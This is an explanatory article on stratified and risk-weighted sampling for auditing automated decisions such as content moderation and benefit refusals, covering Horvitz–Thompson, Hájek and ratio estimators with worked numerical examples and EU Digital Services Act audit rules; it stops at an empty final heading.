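# Stratified and risk-weighted sampling for auditing automated decisions

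## What a sampling audit of automated decisions measures

In a sampling audit of automated decisions, people re-examine a small, randomly drawn sample of a system's decisions to estimate how often the system is wrong across all of them. Organisations rely on samples because automated systems decide far more cases than people can review. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, counted 630 million records of individual moderation actions that eight large platforms sent to a European Union database for the second half of 2025 alone. The statistical methods are much older than these systems and come from survey research and financial auditing.

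### Decisions, reviews and two error rates

A decision is one outcome that the audited system produced for one case, such as removing a post, refusing a benefit claim or blocking a card payment. Leaving a post up and paying a claim are decisions too, and they can be just as wrong.

The frame is the complete list or stream of decisions from which the auditor draws the sample. A decision outside the frame cannot be sampled, so the audit's estimate does not cover it. In *Doing Audits Right?*, a study of sampling in audits of online platforms, Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) point out that content sampled after moderation excludes posts the platform has already filtered out. An auditor who samples only what is still online can therefore find violations the system missed, but not posts it wrongly took down.

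A review is a person's re-examination of one decision to record whether it was wrong, which may be judged against the law, a platform's own rules or the terms of a benefit scheme. Reviewers do not always agree on how to apply these standards, and Sekwenz and colleagues list this subjectivity among the reasons why a perfect reference sample is usually unattainable. From here on, reviews nevertheless count as correct, so a decision is wrong exactly when a review would find it wrong. This is a strong assumption where errors are rare. If one decision in a hundred is wrong, and reviewers mistakenly mark one correct decision in a hundred as wrong, about half of the errors they record are actually correct decisions. The assumption isolates the uncertainty that comes from reviewing only some of the decisions, which is the part that sample design can reduce.

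The error rate is the share of decisions in a stated population that are wrong. Write *y*ᵢ = 1 if decision *i* is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *N* be the number of decisions. Then

error rate = Σ *y*ᵢ / *N*

The impact-weighted error rate is the share of the total stakes attached to wrong decisions. Stakes can be money, views of a post or days of benefit. With *x*ᵢ for the stake of decision *i*,

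impact-weighted error rate = Σ *x*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *x*ᵢ

The error rate and the impact-weighted error rate can differ widely. Suppose an office decides 1,000 claims worth €500 on average and gets ten of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. If the ten wrong claims are worth €5,000 each, the impact-weighted rate is 10%; if they are worth €50 each, it is 0.1%. A regulator who cares about equal treatment of claimants will probably want the plain rate, while a treasurer will probably want the weighted one.

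An error rate also means little unless its population is specified, as the platforms' own figures show. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires them to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation. The reporting templates in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) include accuracy, precision and recall. On the usual definitions, accuracy is the share of all items classified correctly, precision is the share of flagged items that broke the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items that were flagged. In the table that Trujillo and colleagues compiled, YouTube's figures for user content are an accuracy of 0.9892, a precision of 0.8635 and a recall of 0.0015.

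By YouTube's self-reported figures, the error rate is about 1.1% among all items, about 14% among flagged items and 99.85% among items that broke the rules. All three can be true if only about 1.1% of the items broke the rules and the system missed nearly every one of them. A system can therefore be described as "99% accurate" while catching almost no violations. The figures are poor evidence about YouTube itself, because they are self-reported and YouTube gave ranges where the template called for averages.

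### Why someone has to draw a sample

Complaint numbers can be a misleading guide to an organisation's error rate. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy tries to infer an error rate from Meta's published figures. In late 2024, Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled from one quarter to the next, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled.

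Some of the extra removals were therefore probably mistakes. Nobody outside the company can work out how many, because not everyone whose post Meta wrongly blocks will appeal, and some groups appeal more readily than others. Davy concludes that counts of actions and appeals cannot measure accuracy, and that people have to judge the content itself, which platforms can do on a sample. The same argument applies to refused benefits or blocked payments, wherever the people affected choose whether to complain. The EU's reporting templates name precision and recall, so Davy's claim that they left the definition of metrics untouched is too strong. However, the instructions for those fields don't prescribe a sampling method.

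EU law goes further for audits. The largest platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. There were 28 such services in August 2026, according to Erkul Dayanc (2026) in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*. Article 12 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), unchanged by a March 2024 correction, governs any audit evidence that rests on a sample. The auditor must choose the sample's size and method to minimise the risk of overlooking a relevant misstatement, and the platform may not interfere. The sample must be representative and, where appropriate, take account of changes in the service during the period and of groups such as minors. The audit report must justify both size and method. The recitals add that auditors should, for example, sample from the separate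 cohorts that personalisation creates, or state and defend the margin of error. Article 12 does not require every item to have the same chance of selection, and it sets no minimum number of reviews.

### A simple random sample of 1,000 decisions

In this invented example, a system makes 100,000 decisions a month and an organisation can pay for 1,000 reviews. Each decision has a risk score, computed before any review, that tends to be higher where an error is more likely. The auditor sorts the decisions into three bands by score. A real auditor would know only the number of decisions in each band.

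| Band of the risk score | Decisions | Share wrong | Wrong decisions | Average number in a simple random sample of 1,000 | Average number of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90,000 | 0.5% | 450 | 900 | 4.5 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 5% | 450 | 90 | 4.5 |
| High | 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 10 | 3 |
| All | 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 1,000 | 12 |

Simple random sampling, the most basic design, ignores the bands. A computer picks 1,000 of the 100,000 decisions so that every possible set of 1,000 is equally likely. Each decision has a 1 in 100 chance of being picked, and the auditor uses the share of wrong decisions in the sample to estimate the share for the whole month.

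On average the sample contains 12 errors, which gives the true rate of 1.2%. But one sample might contain 9 errors, giving an estimate of 0.9%, and another 16, giving an estimate of 1.6%. The auditor draws only one sample and cannot tell from the result whether the estimate is close to the true rate, so statisticians judge the method by the estimates it would produce if the auditor sampled the same month's decisions many times.

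Bias is the difference between the true rate and the average estimate over all the samples that the random draw could have produced. Simple random sampling has no bias. This property, called design-unbiasedness, comes from the draw alone and does not depend on where the errors lie or how good the risk score is.

Variance describes the scatter. It is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, and its square root, the standard error, expresses the scatter in the same units as the error rate. For a true rate *p*, a sample of *n* and a population of *N*, the standard error under simple random sampling is very nearly

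√[ *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* × (1 − *n*/*N*) ]

which here comes to √(0.012 × 0.988 / 1,000 × 0.99), or about 0.34 percentage points.

Bias and variance are separate faults. Suppose the auditor reviews all 1,000 decisions in the high band and reports their error rate as that of the whole system. The result is 30% every time, so it has no variance, but it is 28.8 percentage points too high, and repeating the audit would not reveal the mistake.

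The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. About 95% of the samples that the auditor might have drawn give an interval that contains the true rate. An estimate of exactly 1.2% gives an interval of about 0.5% to 1.9%, or 530 to 1,870 wrong decisions in the month. Since the auditor does not know *p*, they use the sample's error rate in the formula instead. A sample with 9 errors gives an interval of about 0.3% to 1.5%, which contains the true rate, but a sample with only 5 gives about 0.1% to 0.9%, which is too low. With so few errors in the sample, the 95% figure is only approximate.

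Whether such a range is good enough depends on the materiality threshold, the level of deviation beyond which the auditor's conclusion would change. Auditors under the EU rules have to state this threshold. If it were an error rate of 1.5%, the interval from 0.5% to 1.9% would include it, and the auditor could not say with 95% confidence that the system passes.

More reviews would narrow the range, but slowly. An auditor needs nearly four times as many reviews to halve the standard error, and about 10,600 reviews to bring it down to 0.1 percentage points. The size of the population hardly matters. If the system made 100 million decisions a month with the same error rate, 1,000 reviews would still give a standard error of 0.34 percentage points. The number of reviews therefore limits the precision of a simple random sample, and an auditor who cannot add reviews has to allocate them differently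 to improve precision.

### Reasons to sample unequally

Simple random sampling does not use what the auditor already knows about the decisions, which here is their risk scores. The high and middle bands hold 10% of the decisions and 62.5% of the errors. Yet a simple random sample of 1,000 puts about 900 reviews into the low band, where roughly 199 out of 200 confirm that the system was right. The high band has a quarter of all errors but gets only about ten reviews. The standard error of its estimated error rate is therefore about 14 percentage points, so the auditor can say hardly anything about that band.

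An auditor who wants an impact-weighted error rate also has good reason to sample large cases more often, even if they are no more likely to be wrong than small ones. If a few hundred decisions account for most of the money, a sample that gives every decision the same chance of selection may contain only two or three of them, and the estimated rate will depend heavily on which ones are drawn.

A sample can also contain too few decisions from a small group to estimate its error rate well. The largest platforms must report accuracy separately for each of the 24 official languages of the EU's member states. A language that accounts for 1% of the decisions would get about ten of 1,000 reviews. If 5% of the decisions in that language were wrong, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points, larger than the error rate itself, and the reviewers would most likely find no errors. Comparing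 such a language with a larger one therefore requires reviewing many more of its decisions than a proportional sample would include.

The audit should still measure the error rate, which means estimating how many of all decisions are wrong, including those that nobody reviews. Searching for errors is a different task, where the aim is to find as many wrong decisions as possible so that someone can correct them. An auditor who used all 1,000 reviews on the high band would find about 300 errors instead of 12, but would learn nothing about the 900 errors in the other two bands.

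Sekwenz and colleagues mention that unequal chances of selection can make a sample less representative. If the auditor does not know the chances or ignores them, a sample with too many high-band decisions will give an error rate that is far too high. The auditor can remove this bias by weighting each finding by the inverse of its decision's chance of selection, provided they set every chance before the draw and left none at zero.

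## Inclusion probabilities and the Horvitz–Thompson estimator

The Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights each finding by the inverse of its decision's chance of selection. Horvitz and Thompson (1952) published it in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*. Narain had published it a year earlier, so some statisticians add his name to it, as Chauvet (2014) does in *A note on the consistency of the Narain-Horvitz-Thompson estimator*.

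### Inclusion probabilities and design weights

The inclusion probability πᵢ is the chance that decision *i* enters the sample. It is known and fixed before review. In a simple random sample of 1,000 decisions from 100,000, every πᵢ is 0.01. In other designs the πᵢ can differ, but they always add up to the expected number of reviews.

The design weight is 1/πᵢ. Strief and Meeden, in *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, give the usual interpretation of a weight as the number of population units the sampled unit represents. A decision with a 1 in 900 chance of selection represents itself and 899 others.

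The joint inclusion probability πᵢⱼ is the chance that decisions *i* and *j* both enter the sample. If the draws are independent, πᵢⱼ is πᵢ × πⱼ. When the number of reviews is fixed, πᵢⱼ is usually a little smaller, because each decision that enters leaves one fewer place for the rest. In the simple random sample, it is 0.01 × 999/99,999, about 0.1% below 0.01². Joint probabilities affect the variance of the estimate but not the estimate itself.

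### The estimator and why it is unbiased

Let *T* be the number of wrong decisions in the population, so that *T* = Σ *y*ᵢ. Let δᵢ be a sampling indicator, which is 1 if decision *i* enters the sample and 0 if it does not. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator adds up the findings in the sample, each multiplied by its design weight. Because δᵢ is zero for every decision outside the sample, the sum can run over all *N* decisions:

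*T̂* = Σ δᵢ*y*ᵢ/πᵢ

E(*T̂*) = Σ E(δᵢ)*y*ᵢ/πᵢ

E(*T̂*) = Σ πᵢ*y*ᵢ/πᵢ = Σ *y*ᵢ = *T*

The second line holds because δᵢ is the only random quantity in the sum. The third holds because the average of an indicator is the probability that it equals 1. Dividing *T̂* by *N* gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. The proof works for any pattern of errors and doesn't require independent draws.

In the running example, suppose the auditor assigns 100 of the 1,000 reviews to the low band, 400 to the middle band and 500 to the high band, and draws a simple random sample within each.

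| Band | Decisions | Reviews | Inclusion probability | Design weight | Average number of errors found | Errors found × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90,000 | 100 | 1/900 | 900 | 0.5 | 450 |
| Middle | 9,000 | 400 | 2/45 | 22.5 | 20 | 450 |
| High | 1,000 | 500 | 1/2 | 2 | 150 | 300 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | | | 170.5 | 1,200 |

On average, about 17% of the sampled decisions are wrong, roughly fourteen times the true rate, because half of the reviews went to the band with the highest error rate. The weighted total averages 1,200 errors in 100,000 decisions, which matches the true rate of 1.2%. One error in the low band has the same weight as 450 errors in the high band.

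### The variance under Poisson sampling

The variance is easiest to derive under Poisson sampling, where a computer makes an independent random draw for each decision with its own probability πᵢ. An indicator with probability πᵢ has variance πᵢ(1 − πᵢ), and the variances of independent terms add up:

Var(*T̂*) = Σ (*y*ᵢ/πᵢ)² πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) = Σ *y*ᵢ²(1/πᵢ − 1)

Since *y*ᵢ is 0 or 1, correct decisions add nothing to the variance and each wrong decision adds its design weight minus one. With the weights in the table, an error adds 899 in the low band, 21.5 in the middle band and 1 in the high band, so rare errors with large weights can account for most of the variance.

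The drawback of Poisson sampling is that the number of reviews varies. With the probabilities in the table it averages 1,000, but about one sample in twenty would have fewer than 947 or more than 1,053. Skalnes and Oberst (2026) point out in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* that this variation is awkward when the budget is fixed and can also make the estimate less precise.

The loss of precision depends on what the auditor counts. With equal inclusion probabilities of 0.01, the estimated number of wrong decisions has a standard error of √(1,200 × 99), or about 345. This is 0.34 percentage points of the total, practically the same as under simple random sampling. The estimated number of correct decisions has a much larger standard error of √(98,800 × 99), or about 3,130, which is 3.1 percentage points. If the computer happens to select 1,050 decisions, this estimate will be about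 5% too high and may exceed the total number of decisions. If the sample size is fixed at 1,000, the two estimates always add up to 100,000, so they have the same standard error.

Conditional Poisson sampling fixes the number of reviews. In principle, the computer repeats the Poisson draw until it selects exactly the planned number of decisions, although faster algorithms exist. Discarding draws of the wrong size changes the inclusion probabilities, so the software has to adjust each decision's chance of selection in the Poisson draw beforehand to achieve the intended πᵢ. Skalnes and Oberst prove that in large samples this design is at least as precise as Poisson sampling with the same inclusion probabilities.

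### Why fixed-size designs need joint probabilities

With a fixed number of reviews, selecting one decision makes it less likely that another enters. The indicators are no longer independent, and the variance has a term for every pair of decisions:

Var(*T̂*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ (πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ)(*y*ᵢ/πᵢ)(*y*ⱼ/πⱼ), with πᵢᵢ = πᵢ

If the sample size is always *n*, then for any decision *i* both Σⱼ πᵢⱼ and Σⱼ πᵢπⱼ equal *n*πᵢ. The differences πᵢⱼ − πᵢπⱼ therefore add up to zero over *j*, which makes it possible to rewrite the variance in the form that Sen, and Yates and Grundy, published in 1953:

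Var(*T̂*) = Σ (πᵢπⱼ − πᵢⱼ)(*y*ᵢ/πᵢ − *y*ⱼ/πⱼ)², summed once over each pair

In this form, only differences between the weighted values of two decisions contribute to the variance. *Variance Estimation Under Local Pivotal Methods* (2026) notes that this form reduces to the ordinary variance formula for a simple random sample.

To estimate the variance from the sample, the auditor divides the term for each sampled pair by πᵢⱼ, just as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each finding by πᵢ. *Sampling Designs on Finite Populations with Spreading Control Parameters* (2017) states that this Sen–Yates–Grundy estimator cannot be negative if no πᵢⱼ exceeds πᵢπⱼ. The variance estimator that Horvitz and Thompson had proposed earlier can be negative.

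Both versions also require every joint probability to be positive (*Probability Sampling Designs*, 2016). Taking every hundredth decision from a random starting point violates this condition, because two neighbouring decisions can never both enter the sample. Each decision still has a 1 in 100 chance of selection, so the estimated error rate is unbiased, but the auditor has no unbiased way to estimate its variance from that sample.

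Joint probabilities are simple to calculate when the auditor draws a simple random sample within each band. Strief and Meeden warn that calculating them can be impossible in practice for more complicated designs. However, an auditor may not need them. In *Evaluation of variance approximations and estimators in maximum entropy sampling*, Matei and Tillé compared 20 variance estimators in simulations of conditional Poisson sampling, which they call maximum entropy sampling. They found that the variance can be estimated accurately without the joint probabilities.

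### What the proof assumes about the audit

The proof of unbiasedness relies on four assumptions about the audit and none about the audited system. Every decision must have a positive πᵢ, because the estimator divides by it. The πᵢ in the auditor's records must equal the actual selection probabilities, because the proof cancels one against the other. Each decision's probability must be final before the decision is reviewed, because the proof treats πᵢ as a constant. Every selected decision must be reviewed, because the estimator needs a finding for each one.

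**Every decision must have a positive probability of selection.** An audit that reviews only the high band breaks this condition, and weighting cannot correct the resulting bias. Each reviewed decision has a weight of 1, so the estimate is 300 errors, or 0.3% of all decisions, which is a quarter of the true rate. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gives a similar example in *Boundaries of Statistical Inference*. A buyer can judge a container of apples by its top layer if the apples are well mixed, but not if the grocer has put the best ones on top. Even a probability of 1 in 900 is enough to remove the bias. Decisions missing from the frame, for instance because someone deleted their records, have a probability of zero.

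**The probabilities are known.** Suppose an engineer changes the selection rule for the middle band without logging it, so that the upper half of the band by score gets 300 reviews and the lower half 100, instead of 200 each. If 8% of the decisions in the upper half and 2% in the lower half are wrong, the sample contains 26 errors on average instead of 20. The auditor still multiplies by 22.5 and estimates 585 errors in the band, although there are 450. Checking the totals would not reveal the change, because the number of reviews is still 400. The new rule would not have biased the estimate if the engineer had logged it, because the auditor would have used weights of 15 and 45 and estimated 24 × 15 + 2 × 45 = 450.

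An auditor who doesn't know the inclusion probabilities can try to estimate them. *Propensity Score Propagation* (2026) proposes a framework for inference in such cases. But the result then depends on the additional assumption that the auditor has reconstructed the selection well.

**The probabilities are fixed before the review.** The low-band sample of 100 decisions contains no errors about 61% of the time. If an auditor discards such a sample as uninformative and draws another 100, the estimates are biased upward, because only samples with a low result are replaced. The low-band estimate then averages about 720 errors instead of 450, and the estimated overall error rate averages about 1.5% instead of 1.2%. The auditor may use earlier findings to set the probabilities for later draws, as long as each probability is final before the draw it applies to.

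**The estimator assumes that reviewers examine every selected decision.** Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 high-band decisions involve long files, and that 60% of these are wrong, against 22.5% of the short ones. A reviewer under time pressure swaps every selected long file for a short one. The 500 reviews now find about 113 errors instead of 150, and the estimate for the band falls from 300 errors to 225. The records show an inclusion probability of one half for the long files, but their real probability was zero. Early survey organisations made a similar substitution when they could not reach a respondent, often interviewing someone "close" to that person instead (Rao and Fuller, 2017, *Sample survey theory and methods*).

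Missing reviews are also a problem, especially in the low band, where each review represents 900 decisions. If ten of the band's 100 reviews are missing, counting them all as wrong rather than correct adds 10 × 900 = 9,000 errors to the estimate, or 9 percentage points to the overall error rate. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about the missing cases. Rao (2011), in *Impact of Frequentist and Bayesian Methods on Survey Sampling Practice*, notes that statisticians of every school need models for missing data.

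### Unbiased does not mean close

Even if an audit meets all four conditions, a single estimate may be far from the truth. In the running example, the middle and high bands together contribute about 750 estimated errors, with modest variation. The low band contributes 0, 900 or occasionally 1,800 or more, depending on how many errors its 100 reviews contain. About 61% of samples therefore give an error rate near 0.75%, about 30% give one near 1.65%, and most of the rest give a higher one. The estimates average 1.2%, but hardly any are close to that. This division of the reviews gives a less precise estimate than a simple random sample of the same size would.

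The estimator usually gets closer to the true value as the sample grows, but unbiasedness alone does not guarantee this. Chauvet shows that it requires further conditions on the design and on the quantity measured. Many survey statisticians accept a small bias that vanishes in large samples in exchange for a lower variance. Rao quotes an influential 1983 paper in which Hansen, Madow and Tepping objected that requiring unbiasedness "often results in much larger MSE than necessary", where MSE is the mean squared error, the variance plus the square of the bias.

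### Relying on the draw or on a model

The reasoning so far is design-based, meaning that it treats the month's decisions and their errors as fixed, and the only randomness comes from the auditor's draw. Model-based inference treats the errors as random outcomes of a statistical process. For example, an auditor might assume that the chance of an error rises smoothly with the risk score, fit a curve to the reviewed decisions and use it to predict the number of errors among the rest. This calculation need not use the inclusion probabilities.

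The best argument for the design-based approach is that it remains valid even if assumptions about the errors are wrong. Jerzy Neyman, who laid its foundations in 1934, wanted confidence intervals that would hold in large samples "whatever the unknown properties of the finite population", as Rao quotes him. Hansen, Madow and Tepping showed the risk of relying on a model by constructing an example in which the model was slightly wrong in a way that routine checks would not easily detect. Rao reports that in samples of 100, the model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Intervals that used a model but based their validity on the random draw contained it 94.4% of the time.

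Royall makes the opposing case in *The Model Based (Prediction) Approach to Finite Population Sampling Theory*. Once the auditor has reviewed a sample, only the remaining decisions are unknown, so estimation means predicting them, and averages over samples that nobody drew are irrelevant. Royall's example is a sample of 32 hospitals, with the number of beds and discharged patients for each. If the sampled hospitals happen to be larger than average, multiplying their mean number of patients by the total number of hospitals will probably give too high a total. The method is unbiased over all possible samples, but that doesn't help someone who can see that this sample is unrepresentative.

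The objection applies to audits. A simple random sample of 1,000 decisions contains about ten from the high band on average, but roughly one in twenty such samples contains 16 or more. Among samples with exactly 16, the estimated error rate averages about 1.4%. An auditor who sees 16 high-band decisions therefore has good reason to think the estimate is too high, and the fact that the method is right on average would be an odd reason to report it unchanged.

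Design-based statisticians answer that the auditor can fix the number of reviews in each band beforehand, or judge the estimate only against samples with the same number of high-band decisions. Rao describes the second approach, which is still design-based. It works only for characteristics that the auditor knows and thinks to use.

Model-based inference is harder to do without when there are few reviews. Roderick Little (2022) points out in *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* that design-based intervals are valid only in large samples, and that the standard interval for a proportion performs very poorly in small samples when the true value is near 0 or 1. Error rates are often in that range. An auditor with ten reviews in a language can learn more by assuming that errors in that language follow a pattern similar to errors in other languages.

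The two approaches also overlap. In the model-assisted approach, which Rao describes, a model makes the estimate more precise, and random selection keeps it valid in large samples even if the model is wrong. The statistician Phillip Kott would instead base the inference on a model and use random selection as protection in case the model fails. Royall, too, values randomisation as a guard against unconscious bias.

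In an audit, the design-based argument seems stronger for estimating the error rate of a whole system. The audited organisation has an interest in the result and may know far more about its system than the auditor, so any model is open to dispute. But a third party can check the selection rule, the random numbers and the list of completed reviews. For a small language or a rare type of case, there may be too few reviews for this advantage to matter. The auditor then has to use a model, pay for more reviews or report that the error rate is unknown.

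## Estimating rates with ratio estimators

The auditor turns a Horvitz–Thompson total into an error rate by dividing it by the number of decisions, which is in the logs. For many other rates, the denominator isn't in any log.

### Rates with an unknown denominator

A benefits office may want to know what share of eligible applicants it wrongly refused. Its records show how many people applied and how many it refused, but only a review can establish who was eligible. Recall also has an unknown denominator, because the violations on a platform include those that nobody noticed. An auditor may also want the error rate in a segment of unknown size, such as satirical posts, which reviewers can recognise only by reading them.

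The ratio estimator estimates both parts of such a rate from the same sample. Let *y*ᵢ be what decision *i* adds to the numerator and *x*ᵢ what it adds to the denominator. In the benefits example, *x*ᵢ is 1 if the applicant was eligible, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the applicant was eligible and the office refused the claim. With *Y* and *X* for the two totals, the true rate is *R* = *Y*/*X*, and its estimate is

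*R̂* = *Ŷ*/*X̂* = (Σ *y*ᵢ/πᵢ) / (Σ *x*ᵢ/πᵢ)

where both sums run over the sample. If *x*ᵢ is 1 for every decision, the denominator is the sum of the design weights, which estimates the number of decisions *N*. This special case is the Hájek estimator, after the statistician Jaroslav Hájek. For the impact-weighted error rate, *x*ᵢ is the stake, and *y*ᵢ is the stake if the decision was wrong and 0 otherwise.

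### A worked estimate of recall

Suppose a platform's automated system removes 2,000 posts in a month and leaves 98,000 up. An auditor reviews a simple random sample of 400 removed posts and another of 600 posts left up.

| System's decision | Posts | Reviews | Design weight | Violations found | Violations × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 2,000 | 400 | 5 | 360 | 1,800 |
| Left up | 98,000 | 600 | 163.3 | 6 | 980 |
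| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | | 366 | 2,780 |

The estimated recall is 1,800/2,780, or 64.7%. Without the weights, it would be 360/366, or 98.4%. An auditor who reviewed only removed posts would estimate recall at 100%, however many violations the system missed, because the system caught every violation in that sample. Such a sample can measure precision, here 90%, but measuring recall also requires reviewing posts that the system left up.

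### Bias and variance

Both totals in the ratio are unbiased, but their quotient is not. The error of the estimate is

*R̂* − *R* = (*Ŷ* − *RX̂*) / *X̂*

The numerator averages zero. The denominator changes from sample to sample along with it, so positive and negative errors do not cancel exactly. Since *R̂X̂* always equals *Ŷ*, whose average is *Y*, the bias works out as

E(*R̂*) − *R* = −Cov(*R̂*, *X̂*) / *X*

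A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard errors, so the bias is at most the standard error of *R̂* multiplied by the relative standard error of *X̂*. Both factors usually shrink in proportion to 1/√*n*, so the bias shrinks as 1/*n*. For the Hájek estimator, *Building Consistent Regression Trees From Complex Sample Data* (2014) proves that the bias vanishes in large samples if the design and population meet certain conditions.

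In the recall example, the estimated number of violations has a relative standard error of about 14%. If the totals in the table are the true values, the estimated recall is too high by about 1.3 percentage points on average, and its standard error is 9.2 points. Four times as many reviews would cut the bias to about 0.3 points and the standard error to about 4.6.

To approximate the variance, statisticians replace *X̂* in the denominator of the error formula with the fixed total *X*, a step called linearisation. What remains is a Horvitz–Thompson estimate of the total of the residuals *e*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ − *Rx*ᵢ, so

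Var(*R̂*) ≈ Var(Σ *e*ᵢ/πᵢ) / *X*²

Under Poisson sampling this is Σ *e*ᵢ²(1/πᵢ − 1)/*X*², with the sum over all decisions. The auditor doesn't know *R* or *X*, so uses estimates of both.

For recall, a violation that the system caught has a residual of 1 − 0.647 = 0.353, a missed one has −0.647, and a post that broke no rule has 0. These residuals give a standard error of 9.2 points and a 95% interval of about 47% to 83%. More than 99% of the variance comes from the posts left up, where the estimate is based on six violations, so reviewing more removed posts would hardly narrow the interval.

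### Basu's elephants

The Hájek estimator estimates the denominator even when the auditor already knows it. The best-known argument for doing so is a story by the statistician Debabrata Basu, *The Circus Example* (1971), in which a circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing only one. Three years ago, an elephant named Sambo weighed the herd's average, and the trainer says he still does. The owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50.

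The circus statistician objects that this method is biased. They compromise on a random draw that selects Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900. The draw selects Sambo, and the owner is happy. The statistician then loses the job by insisting on the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which multiplies Sambo's weight by 100/99 and would have multiplied the weight of Jumbo, the big elephant, by 4,900 if the draw had selected him.

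Basu gives no weights. If the herd averages 4 tonnes, Sambo weighs 4 tonnes and Jumbo weighs 6, then the true total is 200 tonnes and the estimates are as follows.

| Elephant drawn | Probability | Horvitz–Thompson estimate | Hájek estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sambo, 4 tonnes | 99/100 | 4.04 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Jumbo, 6 tonnes | 1/4,900 | 29,400 tonnes | 300 tonnes |

The Hájek estimate of the total is 50 times the estimated mean. When only one elephant is sampled, its design weight cancels from the numerator and denominator of that mean, so the estimate is the owner's 50*y*.

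The Horvitz–Thompson estimates average 200 tonnes. Sambo contributes 4 tonnes to that average, and the other elephants contribute 196 through absurdly high estimates that occur once in a hundred draws. Alan Welsh's commentary, *Basu on Survey Sampling* (2011), points out that the estimate is far from the truth in every possible sample.

The story shows that an unbiased estimator can still be bad under some designs. The statistician in the story also cites a theorem that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator is the only one of its class with a certain optimal property, but that doesn't improve the estimate. The estimate is bad because the selection probabilities are almost unrelated to the elephants' weights, so the story doesn't discredit random selection with known probabilities.

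Hájek replied to Basu in the same year that the Horvitz–Thompson estimator's "usefulness is increased in connection with ratio estimation", and proposed using the old records (Datta and Polson, 2026, *Inverse Probability Weighting*). Suppose the herd weighed 180 tonnes three years ago, Sambo 3.6 and Jumbo 5.5. The ratio estimate multiplies the old total by the sampled elephant's current weight divided by its old weight, which gives 180 × 4/3.6 = 200 tonnes for Sambo and 180 × 6/5.5 = 196 for Jumbo. Laplace estimated the population of France in much the same way in 1802, from the ratio of inhabitants to births in 30 parishes and the number of births in the whole country.

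The statistician could also have fixed the design. If each elephant's selection probability had been proportional to its old weight, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator would have given the same 200 and 196 tonnes. According to Rao, survey statisticians judge the design and the estimator together by how they behave in large samples, so a sample of one elephant doesn't test either estimator by that standard.

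The plain Hájek estimator also does well in the story largely because Sambo's weight is close to the herd average. If Sambo had grown to 5 tonnes while the herd still averaged 4, the estimator would give 250 tonnes in 99 draws out of 100, when the true total was 200. Its bias is of order 1/*n*, which can be large when *n* is 1.

### When each estimator is more precise

When *N* is known, the Hájek estimator adjusts the Horvitz–Thompson estimate for the difference between the sum of the sampled weights and *N*. If the weights add up to 5% more than *N*, it divides the estimate by 1.05. This correction is useful when the estimated total and the sum of the weights tend to be too high or too low together.

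Datta and Polson list three situations, from a standard textbook by Särndal, Swensson and Wretman, in which the Hájek estimator has lower variance than the Horvitz–Thompson estimator: the values are all close to their mean, the sample size varies, or decisions with large values have small inclusion probabilities. According to *Causal inference in network experiments* (2023), the Horvitz–Thompson estimator tends to do better when the values are proportional to the inclusion probabilities.

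Under Poisson sampling, the variance of an estimated error rate depends on Σ *y*ᵢ²(1/πᵢ − 1) for the Horvitz–Thompson estimator and on Σ (*y*ᵢ − *R*)²(1/πᵢ − 1) for the Hájek estimator. Expanding the square shows that the Hájek estimator is more precise in large samples if the average of 1/πᵢ − 1 among wrong decisions is more than half its average among all decisions. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator is therefore more precise only if the auditor has directed the reviews towards the errors strongly enough.

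The running example slightly favors Horvitz–Thompson for estimating the error rate. With inclusion probabilities of 1/900, 2/45 and 1/2 for the three risk bands, the average inverse inclusion probability is 345 among wrong decisions and 811 among all decisions. Under Poisson sampling, the standard error of the error rate is 0.644 percentage points with Horvitz–Thompson and 0.645 with Hájek, so the choice makes almost no difference. For the share of correct decisions, the standard error is 9.0 percentage points with Horvitz–Thompson and 0.645 with Hájek. An auditor who wants to report accuracy should use the Hájek estimator or subtract the estimated error rate from 100%.

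If the auditor instead fixes the number of reviews in each band, the weights always add up to 100,000, so the two estimators are identical. Hájek's correction then does not reduce the weight of an error found in the low band, which still counts as 900 errors.

A simulation by Datta and Polson also shows Hájek's advantage shrinking at lower rates. They drew samples with inclusion probabilities spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.99 and unrelated to the outcome. The mean squared error of Horvitz–Thompson was 4.3 times that of Hájek when the underlying rates were between 60% and 90%, but only 1.6 times when they were between 10% and 40%.

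The choice of estimator also affects how reliable the confidence intervals are. In *Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates* (2026), a study of sampled financial data with a known denominator, Horvitz–Thompson had about twice the average absolute error of Hájek, but its confidence intervals were more reliable. With 5% of the Hong Kong data retained, its intervals contained the true value 91.5% of the time, against 84.9% for Hájek.

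An auditor should therefore divide by the denominator from the logs when errors are rare and the design gives them high inclusion probabilities, or when the inclusion probabilities are roughly proportional to the quantity in the numerator. When outcomes are common and the sample size varies, estimating the denominator is usually better, even though the logs contain it. If the denominator is unknown, the logs can still supply part of it. In the recall example, they record 2,000 removals and 98,000 posts left up, so the auditor only has to estimate the share of violations in each group.

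### What "accuracy" should mean under the Digital Services Act

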